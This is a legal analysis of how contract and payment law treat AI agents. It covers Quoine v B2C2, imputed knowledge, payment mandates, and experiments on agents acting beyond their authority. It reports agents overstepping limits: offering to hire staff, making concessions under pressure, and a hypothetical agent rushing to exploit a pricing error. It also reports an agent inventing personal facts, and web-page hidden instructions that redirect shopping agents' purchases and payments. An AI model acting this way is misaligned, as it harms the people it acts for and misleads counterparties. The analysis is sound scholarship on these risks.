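The main precedent is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided by four to one. It concerned trading programs much simpler than AI agents.

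### How ether sold for 250 times its price

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where users traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. Its chief technical officer estimated that Quoine made about 98 per cent of the market-making trades. Its market-making program took prices from other exchanges.

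On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but overlooked some changes this program then needed. The program could no longer get outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The existing orders gradually ran out over the next six days.

B2C2, an English trading firm, also acted as a market-maker on the exchange. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost all of its trading software, which normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen foresaw that the exchange might one day have too few orders for this. To keep the software running, he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each ether it sold. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

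By 19 April there were so few orders that the fallback price took effect. Two users, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, were trading with ether they had borrowed from Quoine. Because the shortage of orders also distorted its calculations, the exchange's system treated their accounts as no longer covering their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. Once the cheaper offers had gone, that price was B2C2's.

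In thirteen trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,093 bitcoin. The buyers did not have that much bitcoin, so their balances went negative. At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the payments.

B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won, because under the exchange's terms a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website, under which it could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The judges held that Quoine had not given users enough notice of this term for it to become part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to argue that the trades themselves were invalid, because the buyers had mistakenly believed they were paying close to the market price and B2C2 knew or should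 have known of their mistake.

### The majority looks to the programmer

The four judges in the majority held that each contract came into existence when one program accepted the other's offer, although no human knew that the trade was about to happen. They looked to an earlier time only for the relevant knowledge. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Legal considerations around smart contracts* (2021) misreads the judgment on this point. It criticises the judges for deciding that the contracts were "made" when the programs were set in motion, and calls this "apparently nonsensical".

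The majority looked back to what Boonen, the programmer, had known and intended because B2C2's software was deterministic. The same input always produced the same output, and the program did only what he had told it to do. The judges asked whether he knew, or should have known, that his offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and whether he was acting to take advantage of such a mistake.

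Knowledge held at any time from the programming until the contract is relevant, including the knowledge of whoever is running the software. If Boonen had discovered on 16 April that the exchange was failing and left his software running to profit from the failure, his innocence when he wrote the code would not have helped B2C2.

Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had criticized the focus on the programmer in a comment on the trial decision. They thought it unrealistic to attribute knowledge of a future mistake to a past programmer "a la Nostradamus". The majority quoted them and replied that a programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake, not its details.

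The trial judge accepted that Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that he never thought there was a real possibility anyone would pay it. His email did not count against him, because he sent it after the trades. The majority added that someone who had planned to exploit a breakdown would probably not have reported it.

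Quoine also failed because the buyers' mistake did not concern a term of the contract. The judges compared the mistake to one in an English case from 2008, in which a company settled a claim over a ship's delay after its employee got the unloading date wrong. The other side noticed and said nothing, but the settlement stood because the date was not one of its terms. The majority thought Pulsar and Tomita had been wrong about whether the exchange would work properly. Their orders were to buy at the best available price, and the exchange had carried them out.

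### Lord Mance looks to a reasonable trader

Lord Mance, a former Deputy President of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He agreed that this was not strictly a mistake about a term, since the programs had followed their instructions. But he would have used equity, the more flexible part of judge-made law, to let Quoine undo the trades.

His test was whether any reasonable trader on that exchange who knew what had happened could have thought that the trades were anything but the result of a gross error. He was sure that nobody could, and Boonen's email showed that Boonen had not thought so either. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who trade by computer accept some risks, but not the risk of a contract that anyone who learned of it would immediately recognise as an error.

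The majority considered this kind of test artificial. The parties had chosen to trade without a final check of the terms, and the judges saw no reason to give them one afterwards. Lord Mance replied that courts constantly ask what a reasonable person would have understood when they apply contract law. He also pointed out that the law of mistake exists even though parties could write their own terms for most mistakes.

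Lord Mance's result seems fairer on these facts. B2C2 stood to gain about 3,080 bitcoin because Quoine had mishandled a password change. The majority's test is also very hard for a mistaken party to satisfy, because it protects a programmer who can imagine one honest reason, however unlikely, why somebody might pay the price. Boonen's reason was an "unfathomable" market event of a kind that had never occurred. The test gives even more protection to a programmer who gives little thought to who might accept a strange price.

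The best argument for the majority is certainty. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges, and traders who build one deal on another need to know that the first will stand. Lord Mance answered that equity could refuse to undo a trade if the bitcoin had passed to an innocent buyer, and nobody had suggested that reversal would cause B2C2 any detriment. Certainty is still a concern with less extreme errors, because reasonable traders might disagree about whether twice the market rate is wrong on a volatile evening, even though everyone can see that 250 times is.

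### Thirty sofas at £20

Suppose a hotel owner uses an AI purchasing agent built on a language model and tells it to furnish 30 rooms for under £40,000. The hotel's agent asks a furniture shop's AI agent for the price of a £1,000 sofa. The shop's agent misreads its price list and quotes £20. The hotel's agent orders 30 sofas for £600 while everyone at both businesses is asleep. Its log includes the sentence "The price is probably an error, so I should order before the shop corrects it."

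Unlike Quoine, the shop can probably show a mistake about a term, because it told its agent to charge £1,000 and the contract has a different price. Its argument would be weaker if it had told the agent to charge whatever the sofa would fetch, because it would have had no intended price to compare with the quote.

The hotel's knowledge is harder to establish. The majority's rule was made for deterministic programs, and the trial judge expressly left open how the law should treat artificial intelligence that might "have a mind of its own". Nobody wrote a rule telling the hotel's agent what to do about a £20 sofa. The developer trained a general-purpose model and has never heard of the hotel, while the owner supplied only a task and a budget. A court would find no programmer who knew that the price must be wrong, although the log contains that conclusion. The case is easy under Lord Mance's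 test, since any hotel owner who saw the order would realise that something had gone wrong.

### Counting only the deployer's knowledge

A court could adapt the majority's rule by looking to the deployer's knowledge instead of the programmer's. The trial judge's reasoning in *Quoine* gives this some support. He said that the relevant knowledge for a kitchen blender is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and causes it to work, and for trading software it is that of whoever was responsible for making it work as it did. For an AI agent, that person is often the deployer, who chooses the agent's task and limits.

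The hotel owner would then lose the sofas if she had told her agent to look for pricing errors and order as much as possible, or if she had read an alert it sent her at 2 a.m. and let the order go ahead. She would keep them if she had given an innocent instruction and gone to bed.

A court can apply this rule with ordinary evidence, such as instructions, emails and witnesses. But the rule rewards ignorance, because a hotel that pays someone to review doubtful purchases will learn about mistakes that a hotel with no review would miss. Low and Mik described the extreme case, in which a party that is never aware of its contracts can never know that the other side is mistaken, and so would be immune. Courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but an owner who leaves routine purchases to software she bought for that purpose is hardly wilfully blind.

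Blycha and colleagues argue, in the context of negligence, that after so many published incidents a deployer "knows or ought to know" that AI agents may exceed their instructions. But, as with a seller's own pricing errors, that general knowledge does not show that the hotel should have doubted this particular price.

### Treating the AI agent's outputs as the deployer's knowledge

If a human buyer working for the hotel had spotted the error, the law would treat the buyer's knowledge as the hotel's own, even if the owner knew nothing about it. Lawyers call this imputed knowledge. DeMott (2003) explains in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* that imputation matters when the legal position between a principal and a third party depends on whether someone knew a fact.

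Quoine made a version of this argument. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, it wanted the court to treat the algorithms as legal agents and attribute their "knowledge" to their users. The Society for Computers and Law's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* reports that the trial judge refused. There was little knowledge to attribute anyway, because B2C2's program calculated prices without any step for judging whether they made sense. The hotel's agent, by contrast, produced a written judgment of this kind.

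DeMott's 2026 article considers what would follow if the law recognised AI systems as legal agents, a step she opposes. The principal would have notice of facts known to the system that were material to its duties. According to Mik's review, DeMott thinks this could "simplify litigation" and reduce the legal consequences of being unable to see what information an AI system holds. The furniture shop would not have to prove anything about the owner's state of mind.

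The law could treat the owner as knowing far too much. On Mik's reading, imputation could cover all material information that the system had available, processed or inferred, and perhaps what it could reasonably have inferred. Suppose the hotel's agent opened 4,000 web pages last month, and one of them mentioned a fault in the shop's price list. No human buyer would have read them all, but the law might treat the hotel as knowing about the fault.

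Mik also objects that imputation was designed for knowledge in human brains. A neural network stores its "knowledge" in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and that knowledge is difficult to extract. It is debatable whether software can know anything at all. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on unilateral mistake in Singapore, asks whether anyone can open the "black box" to reveal what a system "knew", and notes that critics have called neural networks "completely unintelligible" even to their programmers.

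This is a convincing objection to imputing everything in a model's weights. The hotel's model presumably processed thousands of furniture prices in training, but that shows only that it could have identified the error. The objection is weaker if a court counts only the messages, search results and written reasoning from the purchase, because the court can read those without inspecting the model.

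Even then, a court would have to interpret the logs. The hotel's log might list the price as an error in one line and as a clearance offer in the next. Gilbert + Tobin quote a scholar named Oliver, who warns that treating AI programs as legal agents would sometimes require courts to decide what a program believed, a "difficult, unpredictable and expensive process". Oliver prefers to treat anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts as having made an open offer on whatever terms the program proposes. That approach explains why the quote can bind the shop, but not what should happen when the other side knows the quote is wrong.

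Imputation would also be hard to limit to cases of mistake. Frankfurt Kurnit note that it is unsettled whether consumers have received notice of terms that only their AI agents encountered. If a court imputed the agent's comment about the price to the hotel, it would struggle to hold that the hotel did not know about a returns policy on the same page.

### Applying an objective standard

A court could ask what a reasonable buyer would have realised instead of what the AI agent believed. Gervais and Nay offer some theoretical support for this in *The Phantom Agent*, where they argue that legal intent has never been simply a report on someone's mental state, and that courts routinely infer it, impute it and even treat it as a fiction. Companies have no minds, as the law firm Jones Walker notes in its account of their argument, but courts still attribute intent to them. The same reasoning could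 apply to knowledge.

The result then depends on which facts the reasonable buyer knows. Lord Mance's imaginary trader knew the details of the trades and the state of the market. A reasonable buyer in the hotel's position would know the quote, the messages between the two AI agents, the usual price of such sofas and the contents of any documents that the hotel's agent opened for this purchase, but not the shop's private price list.

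A reasonable buyer with those facts would know that £20 was a mistake. At £670 she would probably think the sofa was on sale, so the hotel should normally keep its bargain even if its agent had written "possibly an error" in its log. The answer would change if the shop's agent had accidentally attached the internal price list to its message, because a reasonable buyer who opened it would see that the price should have been £1,000. The court would then be imputing knowledge of a document that the hotel received, and receipt is much easier to prove than a belief.

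Gilbert + Tobin object that reasonableness is an uncertain standard, especially for AI, where "the unexpected is to be expected". Judges also know the outcome, and errors look more obvious in hindsight. Courts could reduce both problems by allowing relief only for plain errors, and only if the seller complains promptly and the parties can still reverse the sale fairly.

An objective standard still seems the best of the three options because the outcome would not depend on whether the hotel owner was awake or whether her AI agent happened to generate text expressing doubt. Courts should also continue to count what the deployer actually knew, since the owner may have heard about a pricing error from a friend at the shop.

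### Logs as evidence

Boonen's email came too late for the majority in *Quoine*. An AI agent's log usually records when each entry was made, so it can show what the agent produced before the contract. Whether that helps the shop depends on the rule. If only the deployer's knowledge counts, a log that nobody read proves little, but a record that the owner opened an alert before the order could decide the case. Under an objective standard, the log mainly helps to show which facts the agent had received.

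Because an AI agent's account of its own reasoning may be inaccurate, a court should be cautious about treating one sentence of it as a confession, and even more cautious about relying on the absence of such a sentence. Experts could rerun B2C2's program with the same data and get the same price, but an AI agent may produce different text each time, so its original log may be impossible to recreate if lost.

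The deployer usually also controls how long its logs are kept. If a hotel can lose £29,400 worth of cheap sofas because of a sentence in its log, hotels have a reason to choose software that records less and deletes its records sooner. Courts can penalise a party for destroying evidence once a dispute is in prospect, but a routine policy of deleting everything after 30 days is harder to criticise. An objective standard weakens the incentive to delete, because the shop could win without the hotel's log. The shop also has a reason to keep records, since it needs to show that its agent misread the price list rather than deciding to offer a discount.

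### Will English law follow *Quoine*?

English judges can draw on *Quoine* but do not have to follow it. The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, considered the case in its 2021 advice on contracts that computer programs partly define or perform. It concluded overall that existing law could support such contracts, according to its *Smart contracts* page.

In *Smart Contracts*, the barrister Castle (2022) says the Commission's advice appears to recommend the majority's focus on the programmer. It would then be enough that the programmer should have known that the other party would be mistaken about a term, which Castle says would broaden English law. He also reports that the Commission rejected treating programs as legal agents because an agent must have a "mind".

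The Commission did favour an objective standard for a related problem. Castle explains that if the parties disagree about what a contract written in code means, the Commission would ask how a reasonable coder would understand the code. Neither approach is easy to apply to the hotel's AI agent. No programmer decided how it should respond to a £20 sofa, and a coder who examined it would find an instruction in plain English and a vast collection of numbers.

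The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) has separate sections on mental elements and on the opacity of AI systems. The law firm Wiggin says the paper explores how hard it can be to prove the knowledge that many legal claims require. But the ten new projects the Commission announced that September do not include reform of this area. Whittaker (2025), in *Future Law Reform*, lists product liability and automated decisions by public bodies, but not mistake or automated contracts. If a case like the hotel's reaches an English court soon, the judge will probably have to choose between the majority and Lord Mance without new legislation.

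## When may a merchant rely on a customer's AI agent?

A merchant can usually hold a customer to an order her AI agent placed if the order looked ordinary and nothing revealed that the agent had exceeded its instructions. On the view that an AI agent is a tool, the order counts as the customer's own. The merchant may find it harder to keep her money, because payment law has separate tests for whether she authorised the payment.

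### What the merchant sees

An online shop may not know that software placed an order. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an optional Assistant that can shop for the user. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the user's own computer and behaves like any other browser. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating the site. The shop sees that a customer is logged in, but not what she told the Assistant to buy or how much she allowed it to spend.

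Apparent authority has to come from the principal's own words or conduct, so it is harder to show against a customer than against a business. A car dealer that puts an AI agent on its website has told the public something about the agent, but a customer who types a request to her agent at home has not told the shop anything.

The shop may still be able to rely on the customer's own conduct, such as paying without complaint for six earlier orders that the shop knew her agent had placed. If she receives a confirmation email for the wrong shoes and ignores it for a week while the shop packs and sends them, she may be liable by estoppel. If she then wears the shoes, she ratifies the purchase.

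On the tool view, the shop does not need to prove authority, but it still has to prove that the order came from the customer's software and not from a thief. A correct password is only weak evidence of this, because a thief may have stolen it.

### How signed delegation works

A customer could solve much of this problem by giving her AI agent a digital document that shops can check. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to do this with OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, two existing standards for logging in to websites and giving apps access to accounts. It has four steps:

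1. The customer logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a token (a signed digital record) that identifies her.
2. She registers her AI agent with the same provider. A second token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
3. She signs a third token, the delegation token, which refers to the other two. It states what the agent may do for her, when the permission expires and how she can withdraw it.
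4. The agent shows these records to the shop, which checks with the identity provider that they are valid before it accepts an order.

A delegation token shows the shop who is delegating, to which AI agent and within what limits. South and colleagues think this would reduce the need for apparent authority. The token would often supply what that doctrine requires, a statement from the customer herself that reaches the shop.

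The limits are the hardest part to write. A customer will probably give them in plain English, which South and colleagues consider too imprecise to enforce reliably. They suggest having an AI model translate her words into structured rules for her to review and ordinary software to enforce. Such rules can easily capture a price cap, but not "something I can wear to a wedding." She may overlook an error in the translation, or approve requests without reading them if the agent asks too often. The identity provider could also track where her agent shops, which is a privacy concern.

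### Payment mandates

Payment companies are building similar records into the checkout. The best known is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. AP2 uses mandates, which are signed records of what the customer has authorised. In Google's original design, customers signed the final basket if they were present for the purchase, or signed conditions such as a price limit in advance if they would be absent.

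AP2 is still in development. Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, in April 2026, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which helps merchants fight payment disputes. The current specification has separate mandates for the checkout and the payment, and a newer version supports purchases made while the customer is away.

Mastercard and Google have also developed Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record that links a customer's identity and instructions to what her agent did. It can limit which transaction data each participant sees, so a shop might learn that the customer authorised the agent without learning her budget. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop verify an AI agent through signatures that work only for that shop and for a limited time. This helps keep out impostors, but a genuine agent can still overspend.

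Few purchases seem to have tested these systems so far. In December 2025, Visa reported hundreds of real purchases in controlled pilots. In March 2026, *Agentic AI Is Reshaping Commerce. Is the Law Ready?* (Zerbo, 2026) reported that the chief financial officer of Shopify, which runs online shops for many retailers, was not yet seeing a meaningful number of purchases completed by AI agents.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in the United States on 13 November 2026, avoids most of the difficulty for now. Chargeflow reports that customers approve each payment with a biometric check such as Face ID. A customer who has approved a $210 payment this way can hardly claim that her agent acted without her approval. OpenAI also plans spending limits and pre-approved purchases, which would bring the difficulty back.

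### A $150 mandate and a $210 order

Suppose a customer signs a mandate that lets her AI agent buy running shoes for up to $150. The agent finds a $210 pair with $60 off for members, overlooks that she is not a member and orders the shoes at full price.

If the shop's software received the mandate, the shop should lose. It could not reasonably believe that the agent had authority to spend $210, and the tool view leads to the same result because the shop had notice of the limit. It does not matter whether an employee read the mandate, because a shop that accepts mandates can easily program its checkout to compare the price with the limit.

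If the shop received only a signature confirming that the agent was genuine, the customer probably owes $210, because her limit was private and $210 is an ordinary price for running shoes. The same is true if the agent used her browser and the shop didn't know software was involved. However, once most shops can ask for a customer's limit, a court might find it unreasonable not to ask, at least for expensive or unusual orders.

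Mandates therefore help honest shops less than their promoters might suggest. They make it easier to prove that an order came from the customer, but the shop also learns from them about limits it could otherwise have ignored. This is fair, because the shop can avoid the loss by rejecting an order that exceeds those limits or asking the customer to approve it.

The outcome is less clear if the shoes cost $148 and tax and overnight delivery add $62. The agent has kept the price of the shoes under $150 but has spent $210 in total. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, predicts that most disputes will concern details like these that the customer never specified. If the mandate does not define what the limit covers, the shop can reasonably argue that it covers only the price of the shoes.

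### If she paid by credit card

The contract determines whether the customer owes the shop $210, but for a purchase of this size it often matters more whether payment law lets her get the money back through her bank.

The main federal rule for consumer credit cards is Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act. It treats a payment as unauthorised if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The cardholder is then liable for at most $50. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) notes that the card networks go further and promise that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorised transactions.

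Because the test includes apparent authority, the outcome could again depend on what the shop saw. If the shop had the mandate, the customer can argue that the $210 payment was unauthorised. If her limit was private, Goodwin thinks the test arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions, so she would have to pay the full price. She cannot keep the shoes and dispute only the extra $60, because keeping them would be a benefit.

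A customer's carelessness after a purchase can also count against her. In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), the Second Circuit held that a cardholder who failed to examine his statements could create apparent authority for an employee's later fraudulent charges. A customer who ignores months of overspending by her AI agent might likewise create apparent authority for its later purchases.

Even if the payment was authorised, a customer may dispute a purchase because she did not accept the goods or the merchant did not deliver them as agreed. Goodwin expects some customers to use this rule when they dislike what their agents chose. The card issuer must investigate, but in practice the merchant bears the loss if the customer wins. A merchant with too many such disputes can face penalties or lose its ability to take cards.

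### If she paid by debit card

Debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts fall under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Its basic test seems more favourable to the customer, because a transfer is unauthorised if someone else made it without actual authority and she received no benefit. But there is an exception if she gave that person the means of access to her account. Under the official commentary, a consumer who gives her card to a relative is fully liable if the relative spends more than she allowed, until she tells the bank that the relative may no longer use it.

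If this exception covers AI agents, the customer cannot recover the $210 from her bank, even if the shop saw the $150 limit. She would have to claim it from the shop, on the ground that the shop had no right to keep her money. Her choice of card could decide whether she gets a quick refund or has to argue with the shop.

Chargeflow considers it an open question whether an AI agent counts as a person to whom the customer has furnished access. The bank seems to have the better argument either way. If the agent is only a tool, the customer made the transfer herself. If the company running the agent made the transfer, that company is a legal person and she gave it access to her account. Some systems let an agent pay with a stored card without seeing the card number. A customer using one could object that she never gave the agent her number, but that objection seems weak because she still gave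 it the means to spend her money.

Lawyers nevertheless disagree about who is most at risk. Goodwin thinks it is largely settled how losses are divided between customers and banks, and that the customer is responsible for what she lets an agent do. Lande (2026) warns that AI purchases could dramatically increase banks' liability under Regulation E. A court could reach Lande's result by holding that software is neither the customer nor a person to whom she furnished access, but the bank would then pay for a mistake by software it did not choose.

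Businesses have less protection than consumers. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank and a business customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure for payments. If the bank follows it in good faith, a payment generally binds the business even if nobody authorised it. A hotel that gives its AI agent the security codes for its account therefore takes a considerable risk.

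### What regulators and card networks have said

No American regulator seems to have decided how these tests apply to AI agents. In September 2026, Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller named liability among the unsolved problems of AI shopping. Later that month, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said it was too early for new laws on AI agents but warned companies against using the agents to avoid blame. In November, Chargeflow found no guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

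Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 are clearer. They make the cardholder responsible for any action of an "Agentic Payment Provider", the company whose AI agent makes payments for her. They also require that company to obtain her consent, use only the criteria she sets and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. If she sets a $150 limit and the agent spends $210, the company has broken these rules, but she is still responsible for the payment.

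The shop could cite Visa's rule when it contests a refund. But the rule cannot override the $50 limit in federal law, and Visa has not added a dispute procedure for purchases by AI agents. Goodwin adds that a provider's compliance with network rules does not prevent customers from suing the provider for exceeding their instructions.

Lawmakers have proposed more specific rules:

- The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Consumers could choose whether an AI agent must ask before every purchase, only before some or never. If the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract, it would have to disclose this and obtain the consumer's confirmation.
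- In the United Kingdom, the Treasury has consulted on whether to change the rules on consent and liability for payments by AI agents. It had not published its response by mid-November.
- Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require documented, limited and revocable permission for consumer AI agents in the United States, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

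The European proposal would leave the validity of the resulting contracts to national law, so it would not determine whether the customer owes $210 for the shoes.

### When an AI agent clicks "I agree"

A binding order does not necessarily bind the customer to every term attached to it. Her agent may have ticked a box accepting 30 pages of conditions that she never saw. Patel (2026) points out in *Contracting By Agent* that a court would have to identify which terms applied and which act counted as acceptance. The act might be her original instruction, a saved setting, the agent's click or the payment. The terms may also have changed between her instruction and the purchase.

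On the tool view, the agent's click counts as the customer's own, and people routinely bind themselves to online terms without reading them. Courts often justify this on the ground that the customer had a fair chance to read the terms. Patel argues that this justification is weaker if the customer never visited the page, so she has a better argument that the terms are unconscionable. He still expects courts to be reluctant to reject standard terms wholesale.

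That reluctance seems right for ordinary terms. A customer who sends an AI agent to buy shoes has chosen not to visit the checkout and should expect a returns policy. If she could escape every term by using an agent, shops would have good reason to refuse agents. Surprising terms are different. In one of Patel's examples, a household shopping agent buys a replacement product and the seller's terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription. A shop that has received a mandate for one purchase should know the agent has no authority to agree to a subscription.

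Where the sale takes place can also matter. If the agent uses the shop's own checkout, the shop can show that it presented its terms in the usual way. If the customer buys inside a chatbot, the shop may not control which terms appear or know what she saw. Patel advises companies to save the exact terms in force at each purchase, along with a record of what the customer asked for and what her agent accepted.

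### Contracts that put errors on the customer

The AI agent's provider may have terms that make the customer responsible for the agent's errors. Those terms do not give the shop a claim, because the shop is not a party to them and they do not show that the customer authorised a particular order. If the customer has to pay $210, they affect whether she can recover it from the provider. UETA's right to undo errors probably does not help her, since her agent made the error.

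The Future of Privacy Forum reports doubts that courts would enforce terms that put all responsibility on users, because such terms may be unconscionable. Stern and Greenwood found that some providers' terms of service instead describe the provider as the customer's legal agent, which can attract customers but brings demanding duties of loyalty. If such a provider exceeds its authority, the merchant may also be able to sue the provider.

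Goodwin thinks disputes between customers and providers pose the most serious legal risk, because the payment statutes do not resolve them. In its example, an AI agent books a flight that matches all the customer's criteria but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She could say that the ticket obviously had to be usable, while the provider could reply that she never mentioned a minimum connection time. The customer has the better argument, since few people would think to tell a travel agent that they want to catch their second flight. But her argument is against the provider, and the airline can usually rely on the booking.

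Large merchants can protect themselves with a contract that makes the provider accept the risk of unauthorised orders. Goodwin notes that small merchants are less likely to have the bargaining power to get such a contract.

### When someone tricks the AI agent

A third party can cause a wrong order by deceiving the AI agent. Christoph Busch warns, in an article summarised by The Regulatory Review, that hidden instructions on web pages could trick agents into purchases their users did not want. Suppose a review site contains invisible instructions for shopping agents to buy one brand of shoe, and the customer's agent orders a $145 pair she would never have chosen. The order is within her $150 mandate, so the shop's checks would not catch the problem.

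The closest contract rule is section 164 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. A person can generally cancel a contract if a third party's lie induced her to make it, but not if the other side has relied on the contract in good faith without reason to know of the lie. Under this rule, the customer could cancel the shoe order before the shop acted on it, but probably not after the shop had shipped the shoes. If the shop planted the hidden text or knew about it, it could not rely on the order at all.

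The customer is in a better position if the attacker steals access than if he tricks her agent into buying something. An order placed by a thief with her password is not her act. Under the commentary to Regulation E, a transfer is also unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the means of access by fraud. This rule should protect her if hidden text makes her agent reveal her card number and a thief uses it. But it is less likely to help if her agent paid an honest shop, because nobody stole her card details.

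### Is the customer's permission enough?

A merchant may object to AI agents shopping on its site even if its customers want to use them. Amazon sued Perplexity because Comet's Assistant was shopping in customers' password-protected accounts, allegedly without identifying itself. On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California barred Perplexity from doing this. She found that Amazon would probably succeed under federal and Californian computer hacking laws because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

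The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. The judges held that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

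The customer's permission was therefore enough to defeat Amazon's hacking claims at this early stage, but it does not oblige Amazon to accept her AI agent. The judges noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and they left contract and tort claims open. Their decision also depended on how Comet works, so the result could differ for an AI agent that contacts a shop directly from its provider's servers.

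Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). It had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a message that unauthorised AI agents violate the conditions its customers have accepted. No ruling on the amended complaint had emerged by early December.

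The Ninth Circuit did not consider whether purchases made through Comet bind the customer, but its description of the Assistant as the user's tool supports a merchant that wants to enforce a purchase. A ban on AI agents could also help the merchant. If a customer agreed not to use an AI agent and hers concealed what it was, she would have a weak argument that the merchant should have asked for its mandate.

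## How reliably do AI agents keep within their authority when they deal?

In experiments, AI agents usually keep to a clear spending limit, but they break company policies more often and make large concessions to people who keep pressing them. The rate of unauthorised acts ranges from under 1 per cent to almost 20 per cent, depending on the model and the type of business. Frequent failures make it harder to treat someone's reliance on an agent as reasonable in law, but a deployer can measure how often its agent fails and its customers cannot.

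Many of the experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, which developers have since replaced with better ones. The scores are therefore out of date, but the kinds of error the experiments found still help predict disputes.

### Concessions to persistent customers

In the first phase of *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Staff talked the model into selling tungsten cubes and other goods at a substantial loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 and added a second AI agent as the shop's manager.

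Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent, and the shop gave away half as many items. But the manager approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, although both cost the shop the item's full price. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, so a deployer that uses one AI agent to approve another's concessions may gain less control than it expects.

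Most of the agent's concessions in the experiment were probably authorised. Anthropic had let the agent set prices, so a foolish discount was an error of judgment, which a shop should normally have to accept. A sale without the manager's approval would be different, because the manager had reserved all financial decisions for itself.

The customers were colleagues who enjoyed testing the shop, so the results don't show how often ordinary shoppers would get such deals. They also knew why the agent had given in, as did the British customer who reportedly got an 80 per cent discount.

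Sellers can also manipulate a buyer's agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' AI agents ordered from AI agents representing restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses advertised fake awards or reviews, spread scare stories about competitors, or included text that imitated system instructions. Customers' agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. Those running on GPT-4o and two small open models often followed the fake instructions and sent every payment to the dishonest business. A business that wins an order this way cannot enforce it against the customer.

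### Commitments nobody pressed for

Errors that an AI agent makes without pressure matter more to an honest counterparty, who did nothing to cause them. Project Vend produced several such errors. When an employee reported thefts from the shop, the agent asked that employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. A colleague had to point out that the agent had no authority to hire anyone. An employee who accepted would have struggled to prove apparent authority, since few people would expect software that sells snacks to have authority to hire staff.

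In another case, both AI agents were ready to agree after a single polite request from an engineer for a contract fixing the price of onions to be bought in January. Another employee then told the agents that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The customer's problem here would be illegality rather than authority, because courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that the law prohibits.

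The first-phase agent also tended to quote low prices and optimistic delivery times without checking either. These errors are the most likely to mislead an ordinary customer because they don't look strange. A customer who paid for a birthday present after the agent wrongly assured them it would arrive by Friday might have claims in both contract and misrepresentation. Anthropic largely fixed the problem by making the agent look up prices and delivery times before it answered.

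AI agents can also invent facts. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them in an office marketplace. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, and nobody approved any of them before the employees exchanged the goods. One agent blamed a late reply on being busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a human online. This invention was harmless, but making up a repair history for a second-hand bicycle would lead to a misrepresentation claim.

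### Spending limits and bad bargains

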